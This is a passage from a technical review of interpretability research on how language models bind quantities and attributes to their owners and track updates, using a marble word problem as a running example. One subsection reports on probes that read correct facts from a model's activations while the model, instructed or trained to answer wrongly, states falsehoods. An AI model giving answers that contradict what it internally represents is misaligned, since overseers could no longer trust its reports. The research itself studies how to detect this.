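Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier information makes later information harder to recall. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard test of it for language models. They gave each of 46 categories a series of values, such as different art terms for "visual art", mixed the categories together, and asked for the latest value in each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates per category, which went up to 400. The same happened when they held the text length constant, so length alone can't be the cause. Most errors were values that a later update had replaced, and telling the models to disregard earlier entries helped very little.

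In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models, asking for either the first or the latest value in each category. Average accuracy for the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Every model did better on first values, where average accuracy was still 25% with 300 values per category. Of the 9,753 wrong answers about latest values that Chattaraj and Raj classified, 56.1% were earlier values from the right category and only 0.7% were values from another category. Most of the rest contained no value.

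That 0.7% is weak evidence of binding, because the categories make it easy to achieve. A model can reject "Baroque" as a tool without tracking anything, but nothing about the number 34 marks it as Ana's. *Compress and Forget* (2026) uses temperatures, stock prices and page counts as a control for word values, on the grounds that arbitrary integers are harder to confuse with one another. In an arithmetic word problem, though, the competing values are all numbers, and usually small ones.

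The studies disagree about which old values models wrongly return. With three values per category, the wrong answers in Chattaraj and Raj's test came mostly from early in the sequence, while Qwen's tended to be recent values and were never the first. The tasks are quite different, since one asks about 46 categories and the other about a single variable. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, the average position of the wrong values also moved towards the middle as updates accumulated. This evidence makes a general preference for early or recent values seem unlikely.

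### Why an old value can win

A model might give an old value because it has lost the current one. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a probe on the final-layer activations at the position where the model answers. When Qwen wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 82.2%, compared with 3% to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Adjusted for dialogue length, the scores were about seven points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the information weakens somewhat but most of it remains. A probe can't show that the model uses this information, however.

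Guo and colleagues propose that old-value errors arise when the model selects which value to report, and they call this attention drift. At the answer position, they measured attention to old values as a share of attention to old and current values combined. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points and not clearly different from zero, even though Llama made at least as many old-value errors. Averaging over all attention heads may hide a shift in a few important ones, or Llama's errors may have another cause.

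A simplified model shows why more old values make the problem worse. It assumes that the probability of copying a value equals its share of attention, and that the current value gets four times as much attention as any single old value. With k old values, the probability of copying the current value is then 4 / (4 + k). That is 80% with one old value and 50% with four. With eight, it falls to a third, because the old values together get twice as much attention as the current one. Plotted against the logarithm of k, the middle of this curve is nearly straight, much like the decline that Wang and Sun found. The resemblance doesn't prove much, because a real language model has many layers, and training could make it favour the latest value more strongly as updates accumulate.

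Causal tests give better evidence that attention matters. An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. Guo and colleagues took 120 texts that Qwen got wrong and made a matching version of each that it got right, by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. They then copied activations from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the difference in answer scores this restored:

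R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed)

Here g is the model's score for the current value minus its score for the old one, so R is 100 if the patch restores the whole difference. Copying activations in the late layers restored 78%, while copying those in the early and middle layers restored nothing. Copying only the keys of the old assignments restored 49%, but copying the key of the current assignment made things worse (R = −21). This suggests that the old assignments match the question too well, rather than that the current one matches it too poorly. However, replacing the keys of all the assignments at once restored only 11%, which doesn't fully fit this explanation.

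Guo and colleagues could test individual heads more thoroughly in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38% of errors on new examples, compared with 9% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Replacing the key of the latest update fixed 93% of errors when the question immediately followed the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation came in between. That text mentioned the old value again, so a binding that is correct just after an event can still fail by the time of the question.

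They also directly raised attention to the current value and lowered it for the old ones. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 88.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.4% to 81.4% in Mistral-7B. The result shows that attention controls which value the model outputs. The method isn't a general remedy, because a separate program first had to find the current value in the text, which is the task the model was failing at.

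These findings apply only partly to changing counts. In all of these tests, the text states the current value. The marble story never states the number 17, so the model has to calculate it from the 20 marbles Mia started with. Attending to the old value is therefore part of the calculation rather than a mistake. Attention drift should matter more directly in a story that restates a count, for example by adding that Mia counted her marbles again and found only 12.

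### Long logs and reasoning models

Newer models that reason before answering handle plain reassignment well. Guo and colleagues tested models on 36 texts in which a single item of information had 256 old values. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly. GPT-4o, which wrote at most a sentence of reasoning, gave old values for 32.

Events are much harder to track when they depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations on 16 slots, each holding one parcel or software file. An operation passes the contents of two, three or four slots around in a circle, so its effect depends on what the slots hold at that point. Some operations don't count, because they failed or took place in a test area. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified what one slot held at the end in 9 of 40 logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18. Nine of the Opus responses ran out of space before reaching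 an answer, so its accuracy on completed answers was 58%. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents.

All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that the slot had held earlier, but this is weak evidence of an old-value error. Each log has only 16 items, and a slot can change contents hundreds of times, so nearly any wrong item will have been in the slot at some point. A simple mistake in following the operations would therefore give the same kind of answer as a preference for old values, an ambiguity like the one in the marble problem with matching amounts.

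The written answers support the simpler explanation. In all 31 completed responses, Opus started from the queried slot at the end of the log and traced its contents backwards. This is a written form of collecting at the end, since it ignores the other slots until they matter. In one failure that Guo and colleagues print, the trace was correct for the 210 most recent changes, then made an error at one step, moving to the wrong slot within a circle. Six of the nine responses that ran out of space had begun updating all 16 slots from the start of the log instead of tracing one backwards.

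### Irrelevant quantities in word problems

The tests above mostly avoid stories. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with actual word problems. The researchers made many versions of 100 school problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added, for a total of 58,052 problems called GSM-IC. They tested early relatives of GPT-3.5, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

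The model code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems when it wrote out its steps, and 72% of a sample with an irrelevant sentence added. Some of its mistakes were clear wrong-owner errors. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, and the question is how much she spends on soap in a year. The irrelevant sentence says that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months and answered $960 instead of $48.

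Shi and colleagues varied the topic of the added sentence, the person it was about and the size of its number. These are the results for code-davinci-002 with three ways of prompting.

| Added sentence | Written steps | Smaller questions | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the problem's topic | 63.1% | 70.8% | 44.1% |
| On another topic | 80.7% | 83.4% | 63.5% |
| Person's name overlaps with a character's | 68.3% | 77.0% | 50.7% |
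| Person has an unrelated name | 76.6% | 78.2% | 58.4% |
| Number in range | 70.2% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Number out of range | 74.6% | 77.8% | 54.5% |

The topic had the largest effect. Overlapping names lowered accuracy by about eight points with two of the prompts and hardly at all with the third. These names were phrases like "Jeanne's father", which refer to a new person but contain a character's name. A model that connected the number to "Jeanne" alone would assign it to the wrong person, so the drop may reflect binding errors. A second model, text-davinci-003, showed no such drop on average when it wrote out its steps.

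The size of the number made little difference, but this is almost no evidence about close amounts, because Shi and colleagues counted a number as in range if it was within a factor of ten of any number in the problem or its solution. For Mia's 20 marbles, both 21 and 200 would be in range. The added sentences also often gave a different kind of quantity, such as a shoe size or a distance to the bus station, which a solver could reject without checking who it belonged to.

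Later tests used more systematic distractors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems with precisely controlled irrelevant material and found that it affected both the steps a model chose and the accuracy of its arithmetic. *DAGGER* (2026) is closer to the marble story because some of its distractors for Bangla problems give other people or places a number of the same kind of object that the question asks about.

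### Several owners, one kind of item

Several people in a problem can own the same kind of item without owning similar amounts. Mia, Ben and Ana might all have marbles, with counts that are far apart (20, 9 and 34) or close together (20, 21 and 19). The shared item may itself cause errors, because the word "marbles" doesn't identify whose number is meant and the solver has to rely on the names.

Distinct labels can greatly improve retrieval. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy at retrieving a code from a long text when the other codes had a different label, such as "backup code". When the other sentences were identical except for the number, accuracy was between 0% and 7%, about what guessing would give, since nothing in the wording marked the right code. Word problems are more like the first case, because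 the names differ even when everything else is the same.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of similarity between word problems by putting ten short stories in one prompt and asking about one of them. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters averaged 87.8% when the other stories had a different setting and 79.7% when they had the same setting. This isn't a clean test of ownership, which would need two owners with the same kind of item. In the printed example, the target story is about Julia's scones and the similar one is about Julia's cookies, so the owner stays the same and the item changes. The dissimilar story is about Gavin's catches.

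Sentence order mattered more. Accuracy was 89.5% with the stories intact, 76.3% when Gupta and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each story, and 55.1% when they also mixed the stories together. In the printed examples every change is a fixed amount, so the order doesn't affect the answer. The further 21-point drop from mixing suggests that these models rely partly on related sentences being next to each other, even though each sentence was labelled with its story. The marble story mixes events in the same way, with a sentence about Ben's purchase between the two gifts that involve Mia.

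*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines similarity in meaning rather than in amounts. It reports that reasoning models became less accurate and wrote more as the irrelevant text became more similar to the question.

### The missing test of close amounts

Searches found no experiment that varies only how close two owners' amounts are, though one may exist. Two papers give some reason to think closeness could matter. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that models were less accurate at comparing quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m when the two were nearly equal. That result may not apply here, because comparisons are bound to get harder as the difference shrinks, whereas Ben's count isn't used to calculate Mia's total. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large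 Language Models* (2025) reports that different numerical facts share part of a model's internal representation and that irrelevant numbers in a prompt can disturb it. This makes interference between owners plausible but doesn't show that close numbers interfere more.

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) finds that models judge how similar numbers are partly by size and partly by digits. For example, 19 and 20 are close in size but share no digits, while 20 and 120 are far apart but look alike. A test of whether models confuse similar amounts would need to vary size and digits separately.

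Such a test could reuse the marble story, keeping the names, the sentences and Mia's numbers fixed while Ben starts with 9, 21, 50 or 120. If accuracy on Mia's count fell when Ben's count was close to it, the closeness would be causing errors, not just making them harder to recognise. The test should measure overall accuracy, because an answer of 18 is wrong whether it comes from Ben's count or from a slip. A version with only Mia would show how common ordinary slips are.

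This wouldn't work for equal amounts. If Ben also starts with 20, a model that begins from his count still gets the correct answer, 17, so accuracy could go up even if the model confuses the two children more often. An intervention on the model's activations could show which child's 20 it used.

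## Intervention experiments on how models mark what belongs to whom

When Mia and Ben both start with 20 marbles, an experimenter could test whose 20 a model uses to answer a question about Mia by replacing the activation at Ben's number with the one from a version in which he has 30. If the answer went up by 10, the model was probably using Ben's count.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, ran tests of this kind with countries instead of counts. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The model may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text links Bob to Thailand, so the model's activations must contain that link. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an internal marker, which they call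 a binding ID, and attaches it to both the name and the country.

### One marker per pair

Suppose we number the pairs in a text from 0. For the entity e and the attribute a in pair k, the proposal is:

activation at the entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at the attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms are vectors that encode the content, such as Bob or Thailand. The b terms are markers that depend only on the number of the pair, so the second pair gets the same markers whether it links Bob to Thailand or Mary to Peru. The vectors b_E(1) and b_A(1) don't have to be identical, as long as the model can match them. When a question names Bob, the model finds the attribute whose marker matches his and uses it to answer.

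The table applies this to two of the children in the marble story. It is only an illustration, because Feng and Steinhardt didn't test amounts.

| Word in the story | Content | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | f_E(Mia) | b_E(0) |
| 20 | f_A(20) | b_A(0) |
| Ben | f_E(Ben) | b_E(1) |
| 9 | f_A(9) | b_A(1) |

When asked about Ben, the model uses the marker on his name, 1, to find the number with the same marker, 9. Suppose an experimenter adds b_A(1) − b_A(0) to the activation at 20 and subtracts it from the activation at 9. The activation at 20 becomes f_A(20) + b_A(1), and the one at 9 becomes f_A(9) + b_A(0). The words haven't changed, but the model should now answer that Ben has 20 marbles and Mia has 9. If the experimenter also swaps the markers on the two names, the original answers should return.

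### Swapping, moving and exchanging

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used LLaMA-30b, an open model from 2023. In their first test, they took two texts with different people and countries, and copied the activation at one country from the second text into the first. When they asked about the person paired with the replaced country, the model answered with the new country's capital, but its answer about the other person stayed the same. The copied country had belonged to somebody else in its own text, so its activation evidently linked it to whoever was in the pair with the same number, rather than to a particular name.

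The experiments kept all other activations fixed during these swaps, so the results are about how the model uses stored links when it answers. They don't show how it builds those links while reading.

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the model links a name to the nearest country in the text. LLaMA models apply position information separately at every layer, which let them change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. They gradually moved the two names past each other until the names had traded places. The answers hardly changed, though they should have traded places too if the model relied on nearness. Moving the countries had a small effect. The later a country appeared, the more likely the model was to give it as the answer, whoever the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards later words and correct for it when they calculate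 accuracy.

The most direct test exchanges the markers. Researchers can't read a marker directly, but they can estimate the difference between two markers by averaging activations. Over many texts with randomly chosen countries, the content terms in the first and second pairs have the same average, so subtracting one average activation from the other cancels the content and leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, did the same for the names, and then exchanged the markers as in the marble illustration.

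| Intervention | Correct about first person | Correct about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' markers | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' markers | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

"Correct" here means correct according to the original text. A model choosing at random between the two countries would be right about half the time, so scores near zero mean that it almost always gave the other person's country. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher, but that control is fairly easy to pass because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little to do with any given task. The last row is better evidence, because making both exchanges restored the answers, when it should have done more harm if each exchange simply damaged the model.

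In a word problem, the model also has to calculate with the number it retrieves. Feng and Steinhardt came closest to testing this with a longer question for LLaMA-65b. The text said where Elizabeth and Ryan lived. The question added which colour the person living in each city likes, such as tan for Paris, and the model had to name the colour Elizabeth likes. It was right 73% of the time about the first person and 79% about the second. If exchanging the countries' markers had completely switched the answers, these figures would have fallen to 27% and 21%. They fell to 25% and 28%, so the altered link evidently carried through the extra steps of reasoning.

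Another variation linked three things in each sentence, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." The shared country makes this similar to a story in which everybody owns marbles, but it didn't prevent exchanging markers from reversing nearly every answer. Because one of the three things was always the same in both sentences, this variation doesn't test a story in which each person owns both marbles and stickers.

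### Markers that lie close together

Since markers are vectors, some are closer together than others. To test whether this matters, Feng and Steinhardt first removed the difference between the two pairs' markers in LLaMA-13b, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave the pairs new markers, built by combining differences estimated from texts with three pairs. When the two new markers were close together, the model still got only about half the answers right. When they were far apart, it was consistently accurate, even with combinations well outside the range of the three original markers. So a marker doesn't have to come from a fixed set of labels, as long as it lies in the right part of the activation space and is far enough from the others.

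This finding concerns markers and isn't evidence about similar amounts. In the marble illustration, changing Ben's count from 9 to 21 changes only the content term, from f_A(9) to f_A(21). The new content may well be close to f_A(20), but the model matches Ben's marker, which stays the same. If the additive formula holds exactly for numbers, the change shouldn't make the model any more likely to report Ben's count as Mia's.

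The formula therefore predicts that, in the missing experiment on close amounts, accuracy would not fall when only Ben's count moved closer to Mia's. If it did fall, content and marker would presumably be less separate for numbers than the formula requires. The formula also predicts that if two markers are nearly the same, the model should mix up who has 20 marbles and who has 900, even though the amounts are far apart.

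### Other tasks, and an exception

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the exchanges with three pairs per text on a range of LLaMA and Pythia models, and the exchanges worked better in larger models. They also tried to transfer markers between tasks by erasing those in the country task and adding back differences estimated from a different task. Guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Task that supplied the markers | Accuracy on the country task |
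|---|---|
| The country task itself | 88% |
| Names listed first, then countries | 87% |
| People and foods they like | 80% |
| Colours and shapes | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
| Random directions | 31% |

Markers taken from tasks about foods and shapes work surprisingly well in tasks about countries, which suggests that the model uses much the same markers for many kinds of attribute. It seems reasonable to expect these markers to extend to amounts, though they transfer only partly even between these simple tasks.

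Swapping biographies between texts failed because each was about a sentence long and the intervention replaced only the first token. Counts could pose the same problem in LLaMA, which splits numbers into single digits. "20" takes up two tokens, so replacing only the first could leave a mixture of two counts.

Markers also appear in much smaller networks. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens, each containing two pairs followed by a question. Exchanging markers switched the answer every time when the training data were varied, but only 23% of the time when the vocabulary had five tokens. The rate was 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. Names and numbers also have fixed roles in word problems, but the 44% may not apply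 to them, because the test seems to have put tokens into roles they never had in training. A network without any attention also reached 100%, so markers don't seem to depend on the transformer's design.

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which the model links things differently. The prompt listed two options with letters, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before a film review that the model had to classify. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this, so they used tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions. They copied activations from a second prompt with the letters swapped. Copying only the activations at the very end of each line, where the tokens were the same in both prompts, switched the answers almost completely.

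Markers can't explain this result, because "Negative" was in the first pair in both prompts. Its content and marker were therefore the same, and copying them should have changed nothing. The activation at the end of the option must have contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

After reading "Mia has 20 marbles", a model could link the count to its owner by putting matching markers on "Mia" and "20", or by storing both the name and the number in the activation at "marbles". Copying the activations at "marbles" from a version of the problem with Mia's and Ben's counts swapped would help tell these apart, since it should switch the answers only in the second case.

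### A direction that encodes order

The first name goes with the first country in all the main tests, so a marker might encode only "mentioned first" or "mentioned second". Moving the names past each other doesn't rule this out, because the activations could already encode their original order.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in activations that encodes order. They gave Llama2-7B texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asked what one box contained. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the model's activations at the box's name in the question. In the middle layers, the boxes lined up along the first of these directions in the order the text had introduced them.

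They then edited the activation for the first box along that direction and let the model answer:

x_new = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the original activation, B projects it onto the directions found, v is the size of one step, β is the number of steps, and α scales the whole edit. Box Z originally contained the coffee. After one step the model answered "stone", the second object, and after two steps "map", the third. Three steps gave "map" again instead of the fourth object, the coat, but four, five and six steps gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. According to Dai and colleagues, the repeats and skips occur because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step sometimes falls short of the next range or jumps over it. They found similar results in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

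The direction doesn't simply encode the number of words before the box. Dai and colleagues added filler at the start of the text, which moved each box later but kept the boxes in the same order. Values along the direction had almost no correlation with the amount of filler.

In texts where the objects lay near the boxes instead of in them, the orders of objects and boxes still matched almost as closely along this direction. The direction therefore mostly encodes order of mention, and a model can use it to find what belongs to whom only when order of mention matches ownership. The two match for the starting counts in the marble story, where Mia, Ben and Ana come with 20, 9 and 34 in turn. The direction isn't much help with "Ana gives Mia 2", because the 2 is a fourth number and there are only three children.

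One coordinate may also be too few when an entity has several attributes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which, for example, Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin. In the activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found a plane with one direction for the entity and another for the relation, placing each attribute in a grid. Moving an attribute's activation around this plane changed how strongly the model favoured that attribute as an answer. Disturbing activations within the plane lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. A second coordinate could in principle separate the marbles Mia has from the marbles she gives away, although the researchers tested neither amounts nor gifts.

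Models can also use signals besides order. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the order signal from one based on the queried word itself. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) find that models rely more on signals other than order for pairs in the middle of long lists.

### Reading out who has what

If a name and its attribute have matching markers, an experimenter should be able to read the pairs from the activations without asking the model anything. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built such a readout for Tulu-2-13b in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. It has to recover six facts from each text: a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two people.

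The readout first uses ordinary probes to detect which name, country, occupation or food each token represents. It then uses a similarity score to assign each attribute to the name whose marker matches it best. Computing this score requires the part of the activation that contains the markers. To find it, Feng and colleagues removed the markers, added small vectors to the names and attributes instead, and looked for the directions in which these additions most affected whether the model answered correctly. The top 50 of 5,120 directions were enough to swap two people's attributes. With 50 random directions instead, the readout never got all six facts right.

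The probes were trained only on simple template sentences, then tested on short stories and Spanish translations of them. The table compares the readout with the model's own answers. A text counts as correct only if all six facts are right.

| Text | Model's answers | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 97% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 26% |
| Template sentences, told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% |
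| Short stories, told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% |

On ordinary texts, asking the model works better than reading its activations. Requiring all six facts understates how well the readout works, since on short stories about 90% of the facts in the two lists combined appeared in both. Part of the readout's difficulty in Spanish was in detecting foods, which is unrelated to binding.

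In the lower rows, the readout was more accurate than the model's answers. An instruction to answer the opposite ruined the answers but hardly affected the readout. The model needs some grasp of the right answer to avoid giving it, so these wrong answers don't quite show that it got the facts wrong. The model that Feng and colleagues trained to answer wrongly in Spanish is a harder case. The readout seldom recovered all six facts, but it recovered most of them, while the model's answers contained none.

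Another experiment tested gender stereotypes, using texts that stated the genders of people in two occupations. The readout and the model's answers were both less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the readout's accuracy fell less. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model links genders to occupations, and some when it answers.

Wrong-owner errors in word problems could have the same two sources. The model might link Ben's 9 to Mia, or it might link the 9 correctly and then choose the wrong number when it reaches the question. Guo and colleagues found, in the case of old values, that a probe can often recover the correct value from a model that has just given a wrong one. If a readout of pairs worked for numbers, it could distinguish the two kinds of wrong-owner error.

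With three people in a text, the similarity score didn't clearly separate the second from the third, although exchanging their markers still worked. Order also affected the readout. In texts that introduced Alice and Bob together, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", the readout was fully correct only 44% of the time. Random assignment would give 25% and pure reliance on order 0%, so the score seems to reflect both order and actual ownership. In 78% of the failures, the readout assigned both countries to one person, and forcing each person to have a different country raised accuracy to 76%. That fix wouldn't suit word problems, where one child can have several numbers.

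### Amounts and events

None of these binding experiments used numbers as attributes. Feng and Steinhardt used countries, foods, shapes, hobbies and biographies, the readout covered countries, foods and occupations, and the work on order and grids used objects, cities and similar items. Amounts appear in an older beaker test by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021). In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, they probed models for the state of each beaker, including the amount and colour of its contents, but didn't test whether a marker connects an amount to its beaker.

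The texts in the marker experiments also contain no events. Each attribute belongs to one entity throughout, and the correct answer is either in the text or linked to it by a fixed fact. In "Mia gives Ben 5", however, the 5 has to count as a loss for Mia and a gain for Ben. The formula assigns each attribute a single marker and has no term for the direction of a transfer. Putting both children's markers on the 5 wouldn't show the direction, because "Ben gives Mia 5" would get the same two markers.

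Models represent who did what to whom. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained probes on three recent open models, including Qwen3.6-27B, using sentences in which one person acts on another. The probes recovered the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream. The probes did worse than a random control on a small part of the stream that other researchers had proposed reading as a list of words. A list containing "Mia", "Ben" and "give" would be the same whichever child gave the marbles, so such a readout could miss who gave them even when the model represents it.

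Mia has 15 marbles after the gift, but no token in the story is "15", so there is no obvious place for its marker. A model could use matching markers whether it updates the counts as it reads or collects the relevant numbers at the end. In the first case, it would have to compute the 15 somewhere, link it to Mia, and stop using the link to her 20. In the second, it could leave the 20 where it is and look up everything connected with Mia when the question arrives, provided it also had a way to determine which numbers to subtract.

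Replacing one link with another is a separate problem even without arithmetic, and *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies it using boxes that swap their contents. It also warns that estimating markers from averages assumes that content and marker combine approximately by addition, and may miss part of the mechanism if the model transforms its markers from layer to layer.

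## Retrieval experiments: finding the right item among many

Most of the marker experiments used texts with two or three pairs. In a list that short, a model can find an answer from order alone. For example, if Ben is the second person, the model can pick the second number. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 pairs and found that this method works near the start and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models depend more on two other signals. One is based on the word in the question, and the other points directly to the answer.

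### Three ways to find an answer

A model that reads the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and is asked what Tim loves can retrieve the answer in three ways. With the positional mechanism, it works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the item from that pair. With the lexical mechanism, it uses the name "Tim" to retrieve the item paired with it, wherever that pair is. With the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer to the word "tea" in the list.

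The reflexive mechanism makes more sense when the question is who loves tea than when it is what Tim loves, where a model that can point to "tea" seems to have the answer already. Attention in these models only runs backwards, so the activation at "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim", but the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can pick up the pointer from the first "tea" and follow it to the name.

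Gur-Arieh and colleagues supported this by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. When the answer was the first item in its pair, accuracy fell to 6% if they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. When the answer came second, the model got 90% right even if that word couldn't attend to any of the listed items.

All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so the researchers wrote a second text to tell them apart. In it, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They saved the activation at the last token of this text, just before the layers where the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the run on the original list.

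| Mechanism | What the copied activation contains | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Copying has no effect | | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the copied activation already contained the finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer, for example "cod", didn't appear in the original list. The model then stopped giving the copied answer, but it did give that answer when they copied the activation from one layer later. So the earlier activation contained a pointer, which works only if the text has a matching word.

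The main test covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, and two of the smaller models did ten. With 20 pairs, position determined almost every answer for the first and last pairs but only about 20% in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the one that the positional signal indicated. The lexical mechanism had most of the remaining influence on the answer when the answer came last in its sentence, and the reflexive mechanism did when it came first. "Mia has 20 marbles" should therefore favour the lexical mechanism, and "20 marbles belong to Mia" the reflexive one, though neither task used counts.

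### How well the three mechanisms explain the answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives the item in each pair i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on where in the list i_P falls. Each bracket is 1 for the indicated pair and 0 for the others. Two of the weights w also vary along the list. The researchers fitted the weights to data from Gemma-2-2B on lists of 20.

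The reported 95% agreement between this formula and the model is a similarity of 0.95 between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. It is not the share of individual answers the formula gets right. Each comparison uses probabilities averaged over 150 runs and considers only the items on the list. The reported similarities are averages for several versions of the formula.

| Version | Similarity to the model |
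|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Position alone, with a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Every item equally likely | 0.50 |
| Position alone, exact | 0.44 |

The paper compares its 0.95 with the 0.44 for exact position. That comparison is a little unfair to the older view, because position alone reaches 0.76 when the formula allows it to be imprecise. The gap between 0.76 and 0.95 is still good evidence that the other mechanisms matter.

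The number of pairs matters more than the length of the text. Padding shorter lists to the length of a 20-pair list gave much the same results as leaving them unpadded. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

A model may well be able to retrieve the starting counts of three children by position alone. This is more likely to fail in stories like the twelve-person ones that Hou and colleagues used. There, a blurred positional signal should make the model take counts from people listed next to the right one. The wrong answers on those stories could be checked for this pattern.

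### Lookbacks: pointers, addresses and contents

These mechanisms concern what a pointer contains. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model follows a pointer to its target, a process they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of information, such as "second person", to two places. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token alongside content that may be useful later, and the other, the pointer, at the question. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and brings the content forward. Because the question comes after the story, storing contents with addresses saves the model from working out every possible answer in advance.

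In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither knows what the other does. The question is what Carla believes her container holds. Llama-3-70B-Instruct seems to answer with two lookbacks. First it uses the order of the people and containers to find that it needs the second drink, then it uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

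The best evidence comes from a second story that reverses the order of the people and containers and uses new drinks, so that the right answer is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model output "tea", so the activation already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Carla comes first in the reversed story and beer is the first drink in the original, so the copied activation evidently encoded "first drink". A lexical pointer to "Carla" would have left the answer as coffee. With only two people, the model relies more on order than on the name, which fits what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for short lists.

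Another test changed the order information stored at the people and containers. The answer switched to the other drink only when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Without that step, the pointer and the address changed together and still matched, so the answer did not switch. Similarly, exchanging both sets of markers restored the answers in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments.

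A third lookback appears when the text says that one person can see the other's actions. Changing only the activations at that sentence, or only those at the question, had no effect in layers 24 to 31. Changing both turned the answer from "unknown" to the drink the observer would have seen. It is less clear what this lookback fetches, because stories with two people leave several possibilities open.

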